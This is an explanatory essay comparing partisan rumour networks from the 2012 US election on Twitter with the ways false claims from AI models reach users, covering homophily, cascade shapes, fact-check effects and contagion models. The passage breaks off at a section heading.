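# Partisan rumour networks as a model for how AI-generated misinformation spreads among a developer's users

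## Partisan followers and AI users as two kinds of audience

A political rumour is a claim about politics that people pass to one another without official confirmation. Scholars have studied rumours since the 1940s, and social media later let them watch rumours spread in real time. Shin, Jian and colleagues found in *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election* (2016) that rumours moved mainly from follower to follower among people on the same side, and that few users corrected them. AI systems are a newer source of false political claims. Some of these claims end up on social media, and others reach people privately through an assistant, an AI chatbot that answers users' questions. How well research on rumours describes these falsehoods depends on how closely an assistant's users resemble a partisan's followers.

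For example, if voter registration in a US state closes on October 5 and a false claim puts the deadline at October 19, anyone who believes the claim and waits may lose the chance to vote.

Suppose the claim starts with Dana, who supports one of the two big parties and has 400 followers on X. Dana posts that registration runs until October 19 and that officials from the other party are keeping quiet about the extra two weeks. Perhaps 150 followers see the post, and six of them, with about 200 followers each, repost it. The reposts could reach up to 1,200 more accounts, though the actual number would be lower because the six have many followers in common. One reader replies with a link to the state election office.

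Now suppose that nobody posts anything. Over a week, 1,200 residents of the state ask a popular AI assistant when registration closes, and it gives each of them the same wrong date, October 19. They vote for either party or for none, most of them have never met, and none of them can tell that the others got the same answer. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) recounts a similar case from an NPR report, in which Anthropic's assistant Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

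A pollster who only counted the people with the wrong date in their heads might get much the same number either way.

### The terms

Dana's post is a rumour, which Shin and colleagues define as unverified information that no official source has publicly confirmed. Some of the rumours they followed were true. For example, a 1991 booklet from Barack Obama's literary agency did give Kenya as his birthplace, although he was born in Hawaii. The assistant's answer becomes a rumour only when a user repeats it to a neighbour, because a rumour has to pass from person to person.

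Both versions are misinformation in the sense of false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Definitions vary. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK government, uses the word only for falsehoods that people share without intent to harm, and calls the deliberate kind "disinformation". The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition, on the grounds that intent belongs to whoever makes or shares a claim, not to the claim itself, and is very hard to establish once a claim has passed through many people. The broader definition suits a comparison with AI better. It applies whether Dana lied or misread a web page, and we can use it for an assistant's false claims without first deciding whether a language model can intend anything.

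Dana's followers, their followers and so on form a follower network, in which posts travel between accounts linked by who follows whom. On X the links run one way. A neighbour can follow Dana without asking permission, and Dana's posts then reach the neighbour, but the neighbour's posts don't reach Dana. Reposting sends a claim along these links. A hashtag is a searchable keyword, such as #tcot for "Top Conservatives On Twitter", that makes a post visible to anyone who looks it up, including people who don't follow the author and may strongly dislike the author's views.

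Homophily is people's tendency to have ties with others like themselves, here others of the same party. If the state's voters split evenly between two parties and 320 of Dana's 400 followers vote as Dana does, that is homophily, since chance alone would give about 200. An echo chamber is a stronger condition, in which members of a group hear mostly from one another and rarely from the other side. If Dana's 320 like-minded followers still read the local newspaper every morning, they may not be in an echo chamber. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, reviewed 129 studies and found that those based on homophily often support the idea of echo chambers, while those that look at everything people read and watch tend to challenge it.

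A cascade is the tree formed by one original post and all its reshares. Two cascades of the same size can have quite different shapes. Suppose 12 people reshare Dana's post. If all 12 got it directly from Dana, the average resharer is one step away. If three got it from Dana, and three more people got it from each of those, the average distance is (3 × 1 + 9 × 2) / 12 = 1.75 steps. The first tree is an example of broadcast, in which one source reaches many people directly, and the second is an example of peer-to-peer spread, in which each person passes the claim to their own contacts. Either kind can get very large. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) contrasts a televised basketball game at Christmas, which draws millions of viewers by broadcast alone, with a single tweet that reaches millions from one person to the next.

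Telling the two apart requires a record of who got the claim from whom, and often there is none. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Message or the Messenger?*, faced this problem with petitions on a White House website. They knew when each person signed but not how that person had heard of the petition, so they tried to infer the shape of the spread from the timing. The wrong deadline poses the same problem, because someone who believes it is October 19 may have heard that from Dana, from the assistant, or from a cousin who asked the assistant.

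An AI model's developer is the company that builds it and offers it to the public, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or xAI for Grok. A developer's user base is everyone who uses its AI products. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in December 2026 in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. A user base is not a network, because using the same product creates no tie between two people. Dana's list of followers shows who is next in line to see a post, which a list of ChatGPT's users can't show.

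Community Notes is X's system for corrections by users. Contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and X says a note appears publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. A note under Dana's post might give October 5 and link to the election office. It would not appear if only Dana's opponents rated it as helpful.

### What it takes for one case to model the other

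Using partisan rumours as a model for AI falsehoods is reasoning by analogy, and counting similarities between the two audiences does little to support it. Followers and users are both numerous, both read short texts on a phone, and both can end up believing a wrong date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows with an example why such similarities are not enough. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments flock together because swans of the same colour do.

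The philosopher Mary Hesse held that the features two cases share in an analogy must help to cause the result one wants to carry over, and that the new case must not turn out to lack anything essential to the known one. In her example of a failed analogy, the theory of heat conduction borrowed heavily from the theory of fluid flow, but fluid is conserved as it moves and heat turned out not to be. Hesse held that this made the analogy unacceptable because conservation was central to the theory of flow.

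That seems too strict as a general rule, because what is essential depends on the conclusion. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, therefore starts from the conclusion. His method is to explain why the result holds in the known case, then check whether anything in that explanation has no counterpart in the new one. For rumours, different predictions depend on different parts of the known case. A false claim stays mostly on one political side because of homophily. But many people can come to hold the same false belief without homophily, and in the invented case the assistant caused this with no ties between users. So the analogy can fail for one prediction and still hold for another. The known case also has features whose counterparts nobody has checked, which John Maynard Keynes named the neutral analogy. There are probably many of these with AI, since the experts whom Baird and colleagues consulted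 regarded it as a major and little-studied means of distribution.

In partisan rumouring, four parts do the work.

1. A person chooses to share. Of the 150 followers who saw Dana's post, 144 did nothing. The choice acts as a filter, and among partisans it favours claims that hurt the other side, so Dana's dig at the other party's officials may do more for the post than the date does.
2. Ties run between like-minded people. They determine who sees the claim next, and so which people get a chance to apply that filter.
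3. The audience is visible. Dana has a rough idea of who will read the post (many Twitter users, according to research that Shin and colleagues cite, think of their followers as a fan base). Readers in turn see Dana's name and can see that others have reposted.
4. Other people can correct the claim, in a reply or in a Community Note. This part matters even where people seldom use it, as in 2012. A rumour that nobody contradicts is in a different position from one that nobody could contradict.

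### Three routes from a model to the public

AI-generated falsehoods reach people in at least three ways:

1. users post AI-made content to their followers;
2. an assistant answers users in private;
3. an assistant's answer reaches people who did not ask for it, through a public reply or a repost.

The table sets each of them beside the rumour case.

| | Partisan rumour | AI content posted to followers | Private answer | Answer that others see |
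|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | A person | A model | A model | A model |
| Who sends it further | The poster, then each reposter | The poster, then each reposter | Nobody | Whoever tags the assistant in public or reposts its answer |
| Ties among those who receive it | Mostly same party | Mostly same party | Mostly none | Depends on the thread or on the reposter's followers |
| Who can see the audience | Poster and readers, in part | Poster and readers, in part | At most the developer | Those in the thread, in part |
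| Who can correct it | Anyone who sees the post | Anyone who sees the post | The user, or the developer | Anyone who sees it, or the developer for later answers |

When users post AI-made content, only the source differs from the rumour case, and only in part. Dana could have an image generator produce a fake notice from the county clerk with October 19 on it. The model made the picture, but Dana wanted it, chose it and put their name to it, and the followers see it for the same reason as before. They may not know that a model was involved. The content may be more convincing, or there may be more of it. Because such posts are public, they can receive Community Notes, and *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) draws its sample of misleading posts from those notes.

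A private AI answer differs from a partisan rumour in both its source and its audience. The user decides to ask but doesn't choose which date the answer gives, and nobody has picked the claim because it suits a party. No third person who might know better sees the exchange. Baird and colleagues point out that false information in these one-to-one exchanges is not public, so fact-checking and most other well-studied countermeasures can't reach it. However, the developer can change the answer for everyone who asks next, while nobody has that kind of control over a rumour once people are retelling it in their own words. Many of the 1.2 billion users are couples or colleagues, but the answer does not reach them through those ties.

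The audience for a public AI answer doesn't fit neatly into either group. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) note in *Asking Grok* that most assistants on social platforms, such as Meta AI on Instagram, work in private. On X, however, anyone can tag Grok in a thread and the reply appears publicly. If somebody tags Grok under Dana's post to ask whether the date is right, and Grok confirms October 19, the source is a model and the audience has partly changed. Many readers are there because they follow Dana, but the thread is open to others, and the person who tagged Grok chose the question without knowing the answer.

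A repost is closer to an ordinary rumour. When a user who was told October 19 in a private chat posts a screenshot of it, the audience becomes a follower network like Dana's. The claim then differs from an ordinary rumour only in its source and in carrying the assistant's name as well as the user's. Several of the 1,200 might do this on the same day without knowing of one another, and the rumour would then start in several places with the same mistake.

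## How political rumours spread on Twitter in 2012

Much of the evidence that partisans pass rumours to like-minded followers, and that few people object, comes from the 2012 US presidential race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Shin and colleagues worked from almost 299 million political tweets posted between October 2011 and December 2012. A commercial service collected these from Twitter's full stream in real time, using a list of names and election terms that grew from 208 entries to 427 by Election Day.

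### Choosing the rumours and reading the tweets

In May 2013 the researchers found 82 rumours that Factcheck.org, Snopes or About.com's "Urban Legends" page had investigated during 2012. They excluded image-based rumours and those that had reached Twitter before the collection began, which left 57. The fact-checkers had judged 44 of these false and 11 true, and left two unsettled. According to one false rumour, Obama wore an earpiece that fed him answers in a debate. According to another, Romney's son owned a company that made voting machines. Obama was the target of 38 rumours and Romney of ten. All but one of the 57 were negative about their target.

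The sample includes only rumours that fact-checkers had noticed, so it leaves out claims that stayed small, and Dana's wrong deadline might well have been one of them.

The researchers wrote a keyword search for each rumour. For the rumour that Romney's campaign slogan was an old Ku Klux Klan slogan, they searched for tweets containing "romney", either "america" or "american", and either "kkk" or "klan". The searches found 439,556 tweets, but many were identical retweets, so there were only 180,300 different texts. Pairs of undergraduates spent 11 months reading these texts. About a quarter of the tweets had nothing to do with the rumour they were supposed to match, which left 330,538.

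The students labelled a relevant tweet "endorsing" if it repeated or confirmed the rumour, and "rejecting" if it denied the rumour or cited someone who had debunked it. They labelled everything else "unclear", such as a tweet that only asked whether Romney had adopted a Klan slogan. The students mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the researchers picked one of the two labels at random. Endorsing tweets made up 95% of the relevant ones, or 315,647 tweets.

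### Two camps of believers

Shin and colleagues classed users who endorsed a rumour in a tweet as believers and those who rejected one as rejecters. They wanted to know whether people who spread one rumour against Obama also spread others against him, and whether they avoided rumours against Romney.

Their method starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each rumour. A cell holds 1 if the user endorsed that rumour and 0 if not. Here is a small invented version with seven users and four of the real rumours:

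| User | Obama's earpiece | Obama's ring has a Muslim inscription | Romney's Klan slogan | Romney's son and the voting machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is to count the users who have a 1 in both columns for each pair of rumours. The earpiece and the ring share three users (A, B and C), the slogan and the voting machines share two (D and E), and the ring and the slogan share one (F). The other pairs share no users. These counts become the weights of the ties on a map whose points are rumours rather than users. User G spread only one rumour, so G adds nothing to the map.

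An algorithm called Infomap then groups rumours with strong ties to one another into communities. It models a walker who moves from rumour to rumour, following stronger ties more often. A community is a group of rumours where the walker tends to stay for a long time. The algorithm uses no information about which candidate a rumour is about.

Modularity measures how cleanly a map divides into its communities. It is the share of tie weight that falls inside communities, minus the share that would fall there if the ties were random. In the small example, 5 of the 6 units of weight, or 0.83, fall inside communities. Each unit has two ends, so there are 12 ends, 7 at the Obama rumours and 5 at the Romney rumours. A random tie would fall inside a community with probability (7/12)² + (5/12)², or 0.51, so modularity is 0.83 − 0.51 = 0.32. Without user F, who spread rumours about both men, it would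 be 1 − [(6/10)² + (4/10)²] = 0.48.

The real table had 176,149 believers and 28 false rumours, 21 against Obama and seven against Romney. Infomap found two communities, which matched the two targets exactly. Their modularity was 0.48, and the maximum for two communities is 0.5. By the standard formula, this means at most about 2% of the tie weight ran between them. The exact match is also unlikely to be chance, since there are nearly 1.2 million ways to pick seven rumours out of 28.

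The same procedure gave a different result for the 4,688 rejecters. Their 27 rumours fell into 13 communities, which mixed rumours about the two candidates. Modularity was higher than for the believers, at 0.57, but the maximum with 13 communities is 0.92, so this doesn't mean that the rejecters were more divided. Shin and colleagues suggest that correcting rumours may be less partisan than spreading them, or less interesting. The data may also be too sparse to show much. The communities average about two rumours each, and this pattern could appear just because few people had rejected more than a couple of rumours.

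The two camps of believers also differed in density, which is the number of ties divided by the number of possible ties. The 21 anti-Obama rumours form 210 possible pairs, so their density of 0.58 corresponds to about 122 ties. The anti-Romney density was only 0.06. Many of the same users backed one anti-Obama rumour after another, while the anti-Romney rumours mostly had different backers. The anti-Romney figure is a bit odd, because seven rumours form 21 pairs, so one tie would give a density of 0.05 and two would give 0.10. The researchers must have counted in some other way, perhaps by weighting the ties, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

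In *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 543 million retweets and quote tweets from the 2020 campaign. Republican sharing centred on a small set of strongly right-leaning influencers, while Democratic sharing was more dispersed. People who draw on the same few accounts will tend to pass on the same series of rumours, which could explain the dense anti-Obama cluster. But Li and colleagues also found that right-leaning users engaged more with material from the other side than left-leaning users did, so a dense cluster is not necessarily closed to opposing material.

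### Retweets, hashtags and replies

Shin and colleagues compared tweets endorsing the rumours with a random sample of other political tweets to see how the rumours travelled. The row on replies comes from the 2015 conference version of their paper.

| | Rumour tweets | Other political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 65.48% | 44.43% |
| Original tweets with a hashtag | 19.79% | 30.74% |
| Original tweets that mention another user | 34.97% | 31.43% |
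| Tweets that drew a reply | 2.62% | 7.13% |

The first two rows suggest that people who spread rumours mostly addressed their own followers and tried less hard to reach a wider public through hashtags. Their use of mentions barely differed.

The gap in replies is probably smaller than it looks. A reply to a retweet normally attaches to the original tweet, so a collection with more retweets will show fewer replies. If retweets received no replies, then about 7.6% of original rumour tweets and 12.8% of other original political tweets received them. Rumours would still receive replies less often, but the ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.7.

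The researchers warn that a few very popular rumours may have pushed up the retweet share. The Klan slogan alone accounts for 94,623 endorsing tweets, 30% of the total. Retweeting is also easy to automate, so some retweets may have come from bots.

### Before and after a fact-check

Among the 33 false rumours with at least 200 tweets, an average of only 3.37% of a rumour's tweets rejected it. That average counts every rumour equally. Rejection was rarer for the biggest rumour, the Klan slogan, which drew 535 rejecting tweets, about 0.6% as many as endorsed it.

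Shin and colleagues then split each rumour's tweets at the date when one of the three websites first debunked it. On average, 91.81% of tweets endorsed the rumour before that date and 91.79% after it. The share rejecting it fell from 3.47% to 3.08%.

The share of tweets rejecting the rumour rose by more than chance would explain in 12 of the 33 rumours, fell in five, and showed no clear change in 16. Even in those 12, most tweets still endorsed the rumour afterwards.

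These figures are shares, not totals, so they would have stayed the same if a fact-check had persuaded half the people on each side to stop talking about a rumour. We also cannot tell what would have happened to a rumour without the fact-check, which may have come out just as interest was growing. The result is therefore good evidence that fact-checks did not reverse the balance between the two sides, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect.

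Satire was the exception. Eight of the rumours began as jokes on satirical news sites, and in five of them endorsement clearly fell and rejection rose after a fact-checker pointed out the source. One had Romney saying he could relate to black people because his ancestors had owned slaves. Before Snopes identified it as satire, three tweets (0.2%) called it fake or satirical. Afterwards 241 did, though that was still only 3.1%. Shin and colleagues think people may not want to embarrass themselves by falling for an obvious joke.

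Even tweets that cited a fact-check often failed to correct the rumour. The students had labelled 782 of the 858 tweets that cited or paraphrased a fact-check as rejecting the rumour. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that 557 of those 782 only repeated the false claim next to a link, often because the fact-checker's headline phrased the claim as a question. A reader who didn't click the link would have seen the rumour but no verdict. Only 225 of the 330,538 tweets in the collection clearly stated that the rumour was false. Another 43 used the link to endorse the rumour and cast doubt on the fact-checkers.

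News organisations covered only four of the 33 false rumours. In three cases they repeated the story without judging whether it was true, which led to more tweets. In the fourth, MSNBC and the Washington Post apologised for reporting the Klan slogan without checking it. The apologies quietened the rumour for a while, but tweets endorsing it reappeared within a month.

### How much the tweets can prove

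Shin and colleagues conclude that rumours moved through networks of like-minded followers, but they did not map who followed whom, and the table of users and rumours contains no ties between people. Three strangers might listen to the same radio host, who brings up the earpiece on Monday and the ring on Tuesday. If they tweeted both rumours, they would produce the same map as three friends who retweet each other. The two camps therefore show that people chose rumours along partisan lines, but not that they got them from one another. An assistant's users, with no ties between them, could in principle divide into camps in the same way if they chose what to repeat by party.

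The evidence that rumours spread from follower to follower is the high share of retweets and the low share of hashtags. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because users can also retweet something they found through a search. The researchers also inferred users' partisanship from the targets of the rumours, since they had no record of any user's party.

The word "believer" also assumes too much about someone who posted a tweet. Researchers can ask about belief directly in surveys, and *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* covers one from 2012 in which familiarity with a claim and belief in it differed widely. In that survey, 90.8% were familiar with the claim that Obama is a Muslim, while the figure for endorsing it was 29.0%. Fewer people (58.0%) had heard that he was a socialist who wanted the government to own the means of producing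 goods, yet the figure for endorsement was slightly higher, at 30.8%. The number of tweets about a rumour doesn't show how many people had heard it or how many believed it.

The Klan slogan supplied 91,675 of the 176,149 believers, or 52%. Many of them may have posted about no other rumour, in which case, like user G, they don't affect the map. The two camps could then depend on a fairly small core of people who repeatedly spread rumours. The next election had such a core. *Detection and Analysis of 2016 US Presidential Election Related Rumors on Twitter* (2017) found that the most active 10% of rumour spreaders posted about half of the rumour tweets, both among Hillary Clinton's followers and among Donald Trump's.

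The partisan split is about as clean as a split can be, but it is less certain what role followers played in producing it and how many ordinary users it describes. The 2012 data can't settle whether ties between like-minded people would help a false claim spread, because that is partly a mathematical question.

### Rumours that come back

In a study published in 2018, the same four researchers examined whether rumours from the 2012 campaign died out for good. They counted the peaks in daily tweets for 13 false rumours and four true ones. A peak had to reach at least a tenth of the rumour's highest daily total and be at least a week from the next one. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025) report in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter* that 11 of the 13 false rumours came back and none of the four true ones did. False rumours peaked 3.31 times on average, while true ones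 came in a single burst, with about half of their tweets on one day.

If truth were unrelated to the split, one this clean would occur about once in 160 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. But four true rumours from one campaign may not be typical of true rumours in general.

Kauk and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 123 stories and 1.9 million tweets from 2016 to 2022. Falsehood on its own no longer predicted how often a story came back, but ambiguity did. Stories that fact-checkers had rated as mostly false, mixed or mostly true returned more often than those with a clear verdict. When the researchers included both factors, falsehood also had some effect, but that effect faded in several of their checks. Their best model explained less than 7% of the variation in how often stories returned, so most of what brings a story back remains unknown. Going by this result, a wrong registration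 deadline, which anyone can look up, should return less often than a half-true story about a candidate.

### Whether one party spreads more rumours

On Twitter in 2012, there were almost four times as many rumours about Obama as about Romney, but the Romney rumours drew more tweets (187,791, compared with 108,376). About half of the Romney tweets were about the Klan slogan rumour, and without them the Obama total would have been larger.

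In the later dataset *ElectionRumors2022* (2024), which collects rumours about how the 2022 midterms were run, right-leaning accounts wrote 79% of the posts and left-leaning accounts 18%, much as in 2020. This imbalance may be specific to rumours about how elections are run, because the losing side has more use for them and Republicans had lost the presidency in 2020.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes, where people who usually disagree have to approve a correction, to avoid the common objection that fact-checkers and academics lean left and so find more falsehoods on the right. In English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, Republicans had written 60% of the posts on which someone proposed a note, and 70% of those on which raters found the note helpful, or 2.3 times as many as Democrats.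 Unfair flagging by Democrats should have made the Republican share shrink at the second stage, when both sides had to agree, but it grew. The number of posts from each party doesn't explain the gap either, because Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample.

The two sides may also react differently to corrections, but this is less certain. In *Rumors in Retweet*, DeVerna, Guess and colleagues (2022) tracked rumours about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and the 2019 death in jail of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They estimated users' ideology from the politicians and media figures each user followed. After the Boston bombing, conservatives posted the two main rumours 2.4 times as often as liberals before the official correction and 9.9 times as often after it. DeVerna and colleagues took this as a sign that liberals update their beliefs more readily, though they caution that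 people who stop tweeting about a rumour may still believe it.

Most of the change came from one of the two rumours, which blamed a Saudi man whom the FBI had questioned and cleared. Liberals' tweets about him fell from 7,740 to 1,014, while conservatives' rose from 20,326 to 21,913. For the other rumour, that the government had staged the attack, the ratio of conservative to liberal tweets rose only from 1.5 to 1.9.

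The Epstein case is less convincing. Before the autopsy report, conservatives posted 24 times as often as liberals that the Clintons had had Epstein murdered, and liberals posted the equivalent claim about the Trumps 24 times as often as conservatives. Both rumours then fell, by 75% among conservatives and 97% among liberals. Conservatives' total still rose after the correction, but only because of a third claim, "Epstein didn't kill himself", which both sides posted far more often. By then it was partly a joke, and one of the researchers' sample tweets parodies a love song. The period before the correction also lasted six days, while the period after it lasted four and a half months.

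The reasons for the overall gap are still in dispute. Conservatives may be more willing to pass false claims on, or they may see more of them. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, studied Twitter discussions of Covid-19 and found that conservatives were more likely both to see misinformation and to share it, so exposure may explain some of the difference in sharing. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* offers a related explanation. Partisans on both sides like to share attacks on their opponents, and in the US the harshest material about Democrats appears mostly in low-quality outlets. A Republican would then share more misinformation than a Democrat who was equally keen to share attacks.

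## When like-minded contact helps a false claim spread

Homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, can help a false claim spread or hold it back. If Dana posts a false claim that makes the other party look bad, and most of Dana's followers share Dana's politics, more of them will want to repost it, but fewer of those reposts will reach anyone outside the party. Which effect is larger depends on how people decide what to pass on, and researchers have modelled that decision in quite different ways.

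### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people who take up a claim from each person who holds it. It counts only people who could then pass the claim on themselves, so it excludes the 144 followers who saw Dana's post and did nothing. Dana passed the claim to six people, but R can still be below 1 because it is an average over all holders, and many reposts lead to no further ones.

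Suppose 100 people start with a claim and R is 0.8. They pass it to 80 people, who pass it to 64, who pass it to 51, and the claim dies out after reaching about 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 people in all. If R is 1.2, the numbers are 120, 144 and 173, and they keep growing until the claim starts to run out of new people.

R depends on people's habits as well as on the claim. If a holder discusses politics with 10 people a day, each of them has a 3% chance of taking the claim up, and the holder keeps repeating it for five days, then R is 10 × 0.03 × 5 = 1.5.

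A lot of online activity seems to happen close to the dividing line. Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, analysed about 905 million uses of hashtags and similar labels on six platforms. Nearly 20% of the labels were within 5% of this critical point (R = 1 in the simpler of their two models), and these labels accounted for 53% of all uses. Near that point, a modest change in who talks to whom can determine whether a claim takes off.

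### Two groups that differ in how readily they take up a claim

Jackson and López-Pintado (2011), in *Diffusion and Contagion in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents and Homophily*, worked out when homophily makes that difference. The simplest version of their model has two groups, which we can treat as parties of equal size. Each group has a growth factor, x₁ or x₂, which is the reproduction number the claim would have if that group had no outside contact. A share p of each person's contacts is within their own group, so p = 0.5 means even mixing and a higher p means more homophily.

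If x₁ times x₂ is more than 1, the claim spreads from a few seeds at any level of mixing. If the product is at most 1, the claim spreads only if

p > (1 − x₁x₂) / (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂).

Dana's post, which Dana's party likes and the other party mostly dismisses, could have x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.2. Their product is 0.3, so the threshold is (1 − 0.3) / (1.7 − 0.6) = 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.64.

We can follow the claim step by step to see why. In each step, the number of new holders in group 1 is x₁ × (p × current holders in group 1 + (1 − p) × current holders in group 2), and the same goes for group 2 with the roles reversed. Starting from 100 holders in group 1:

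| Step | Group 1, p = 0.5 | Group 2, p = 0.5 | Group 1, p = 0.9 | Group 2, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 75 | 10 | 135 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 9 | 183 | 3 |
| 3 | 54 | 7 | 247 | 4 |

With even mixing, the total shrinks by a factor of 0.85 at each step, which is just the average of 1.5 and 0.2. With p = 0.9, both groups soon grow by the same factor at each step. This combined growth factor is the R of the whole population, and it is the larger solution of

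R² − p(x₁ + x₂)R + (2p − 1)x₁x₂ = 0.

Here the equation is R² − 1.53R + 0.24 = 0, which gives R of about 1.35. Setting R to 1 in the same equation gives the threshold formula.

Homophily helps because more of a group 1 holder's contacts are with people who often take the claim up. The share is nine in ten with p = 0.9, compared with half under even mixing, where the other half are with group 2 members, who hardly ever take it up. The claim can then establish itself in group 1 first, which Jackson and López-Pintado call a "toehold", and spread from there to group 2. A claim is sure to have a toehold if p times x₁ is more than 1, which in the example means p above 0.67. The true threshold is slightly lower because group 2 members occasionally pass the claim back to group 1.

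Homophily can affect whether a claim takes off only if the two growth factors differ. If they are equal, R is the same at every level of homophily. Supporters of either party could believe the wrong deadline of October 19 for registration, so the bare date may have much the same growth factor in both parties. Dana's dig at the other party's officials makes the two factors differ. Homophily also makes no difference to take-off if both factors are below 1, since the claim then dies regardless. With groups of equal size, a claim needs more like-minded contact than even mixing provides only if one factor is above 1 and the average of the two is not.

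The model also assumes that a single contact with a holder is sometimes enough for a person to adopt the claim. If everyone needed at least two, both growth factors would be zero, and a claim that started from a few scattered seeds would not spread in the model. The threshold applies only to claims that start with a few people. A source that gives the claim to thousands of people at once can reach them even if the threshold isn't met.

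Which group the seeds are in makes no difference in the model, because even a claim that starts among sceptics eventually reaches the group that likes it. Jackson and López-Pintado admit that this is partly an artefact of treating the population as infinitely large. In a real network, five sceptical seeds might all lose interest before anyone in the other group heard from them.

### How far the claim gets

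Jackson and López-Pintado asked only whether a claim takes off, and left open how many people end up holding it. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and López-Pintado (2018), in *Mixing and diffusion in a two-type population*, took up that question for two groups of equal size. Solving their equations for growth factors of 1.5 and 0.2 gives these long-run shares of holders:

| Share of contacts within own group | Holders in group 1 | Holders in group 2 |
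|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 90% | 26% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 64% or less | 0% | 0% |

At p = 0.9, the claim takes hold in one party but never reaches even 1% of the other. This fits the clean partisan split in the 2012 rumours, although many other processes would produce the same split.

The fewest people in the other party believe the claim when the two parties have either no contact or a lot of it. Belief there is most common with a moderate amount of contact, which exposes people to the claim without eliminating it in the party where it started.

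Homophily can reduce the reach of a claim that both groups like. With growth factors of 5 and 2, the average share of people who hold the claim rises steadily as the groups mix more. The claim can spread in the enthusiastic group without separation from the other, and mixing exposes the less enthusiastic group to it more often.

These long-run figures assume that people can drop a claim and take it up again later. This assumption matters little while a claim is taking off, since nearly everyone is still new to it, but it greatly affects the long-run share. If nobody repeated a rumour after tiring of it, that share would be zero in every row, and it would make more sense to count everyone who had ever held the rumour.

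Related epidemic models have different turning points. In *Homophily and infections*, Bizzarri, Panebianco and Pin (2023) studied two groups with different immunisation rates and found that as homophily increases, the long-run infection level first rises and then falls. In the model in *The impact of behavioral homophily and conformity on epidemic spreading in networks* (2026), people's caution depends partly on their group, and increasing homophily can make an outbreak first harder to start and then easier. I wouldn't trust a general rule that like-minded contact helps or hinders spread without knowing how the two groups differ.

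### Sharing in front of an audience

The people in these models take up a claim at a fixed rate, whoever might be watching. Actual users often think about their readers. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, therefore treat sharing as a game. A user sees an article and knows which side it favours and how reliable such articles usually are, but not whether this one is true. The user has three options:

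- Ignoring the article brings no gain or loss.
- "Disliking" it, which means publicly calling it out, takes some effort but brings a reward if the article contains misinformation.
- Sharing it brings a gain if it is true and a loss if it isn't, plus a gain for every contact who reshares it and a loss for every contact who dislikes it.

Users judge the article by Bayes' rule, but they disagree about how likely it is to be true because they start from different views. Suppose 30% of articles are true, and that true articles support the correct side 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. A reader who is 90% sure that the article's side is correct should give it a 55% chance of being true, while a reader who is 10% sure should give it 13%. In equilibrium, people who agree strongly enough share the article, people who disagree strongly enough dislike it, and those in between ignore it.

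Suppose a poster has 10 readers. Each reader from the poster's own party has a 20% chance of resharing the article, and each reader from the other party has a 20% chance of disliking it. The poster gains 1 point for a reshare and loses 2 points for a dislike. With five readers from each party, the poster can expect one reshare and one dislike, for a net loss of 1 point. With nine readers from the poster's own party, the poster can expect 1.8 reshares and 0.2 dislikes, for a net gain of 1.4 points. A poster who has some doubts about the article might therefore share it with the friendly audience but not with the mixed one.

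Homophily makes people less careful because they expect less criticism, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the "discipline effect". It also has an opposing "circulation effect", because an article that moves among like-minded people is less likely to reach other communities. They prove that the discipline effect is larger when an article's reliability is low enough, so homophily increases sharing, and that the circulation effect is larger when reliability is high enough. The theorem does not determine which effect is larger for articles in between.

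Acemoglu and colleagues also let a platform choose who sees what. A platform that wants as much sharing as possible will show reliable articles to everyone, and unreliable ones only to the side that agrees with them. The more polarised the users are, the more articles it will show only to the side that agrees. They assume that the platform doesn't care whether an article is true, which they think was roughly the case before public pressure mounted.

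The discipline effect requires users to know roughly who their readers are and care what those readers think. If dislikes carried no penalty in the example, homophily would raise the expected gain from 1 to 1.8 rather than turn a loss into a gain. If users also didn't care about reshares, their audience wouldn't affect whether they share, and homophily would matter only by affecting who sees the article, as in Jackson and López-Pintado's model.

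It is hard to tell from the 2012 tweets how strong the discipline was. Rumour tweets seldom drew replies, which we would expect if people mostly posted rumours to friendly audiences, but also if Twitter users rarely corrected anyone. In the second case, there was little discipline for homophily to weaken.

A private chat with an assistant has no audience, so the game begins only if the user posts the answer.

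### When one exposure is not enough

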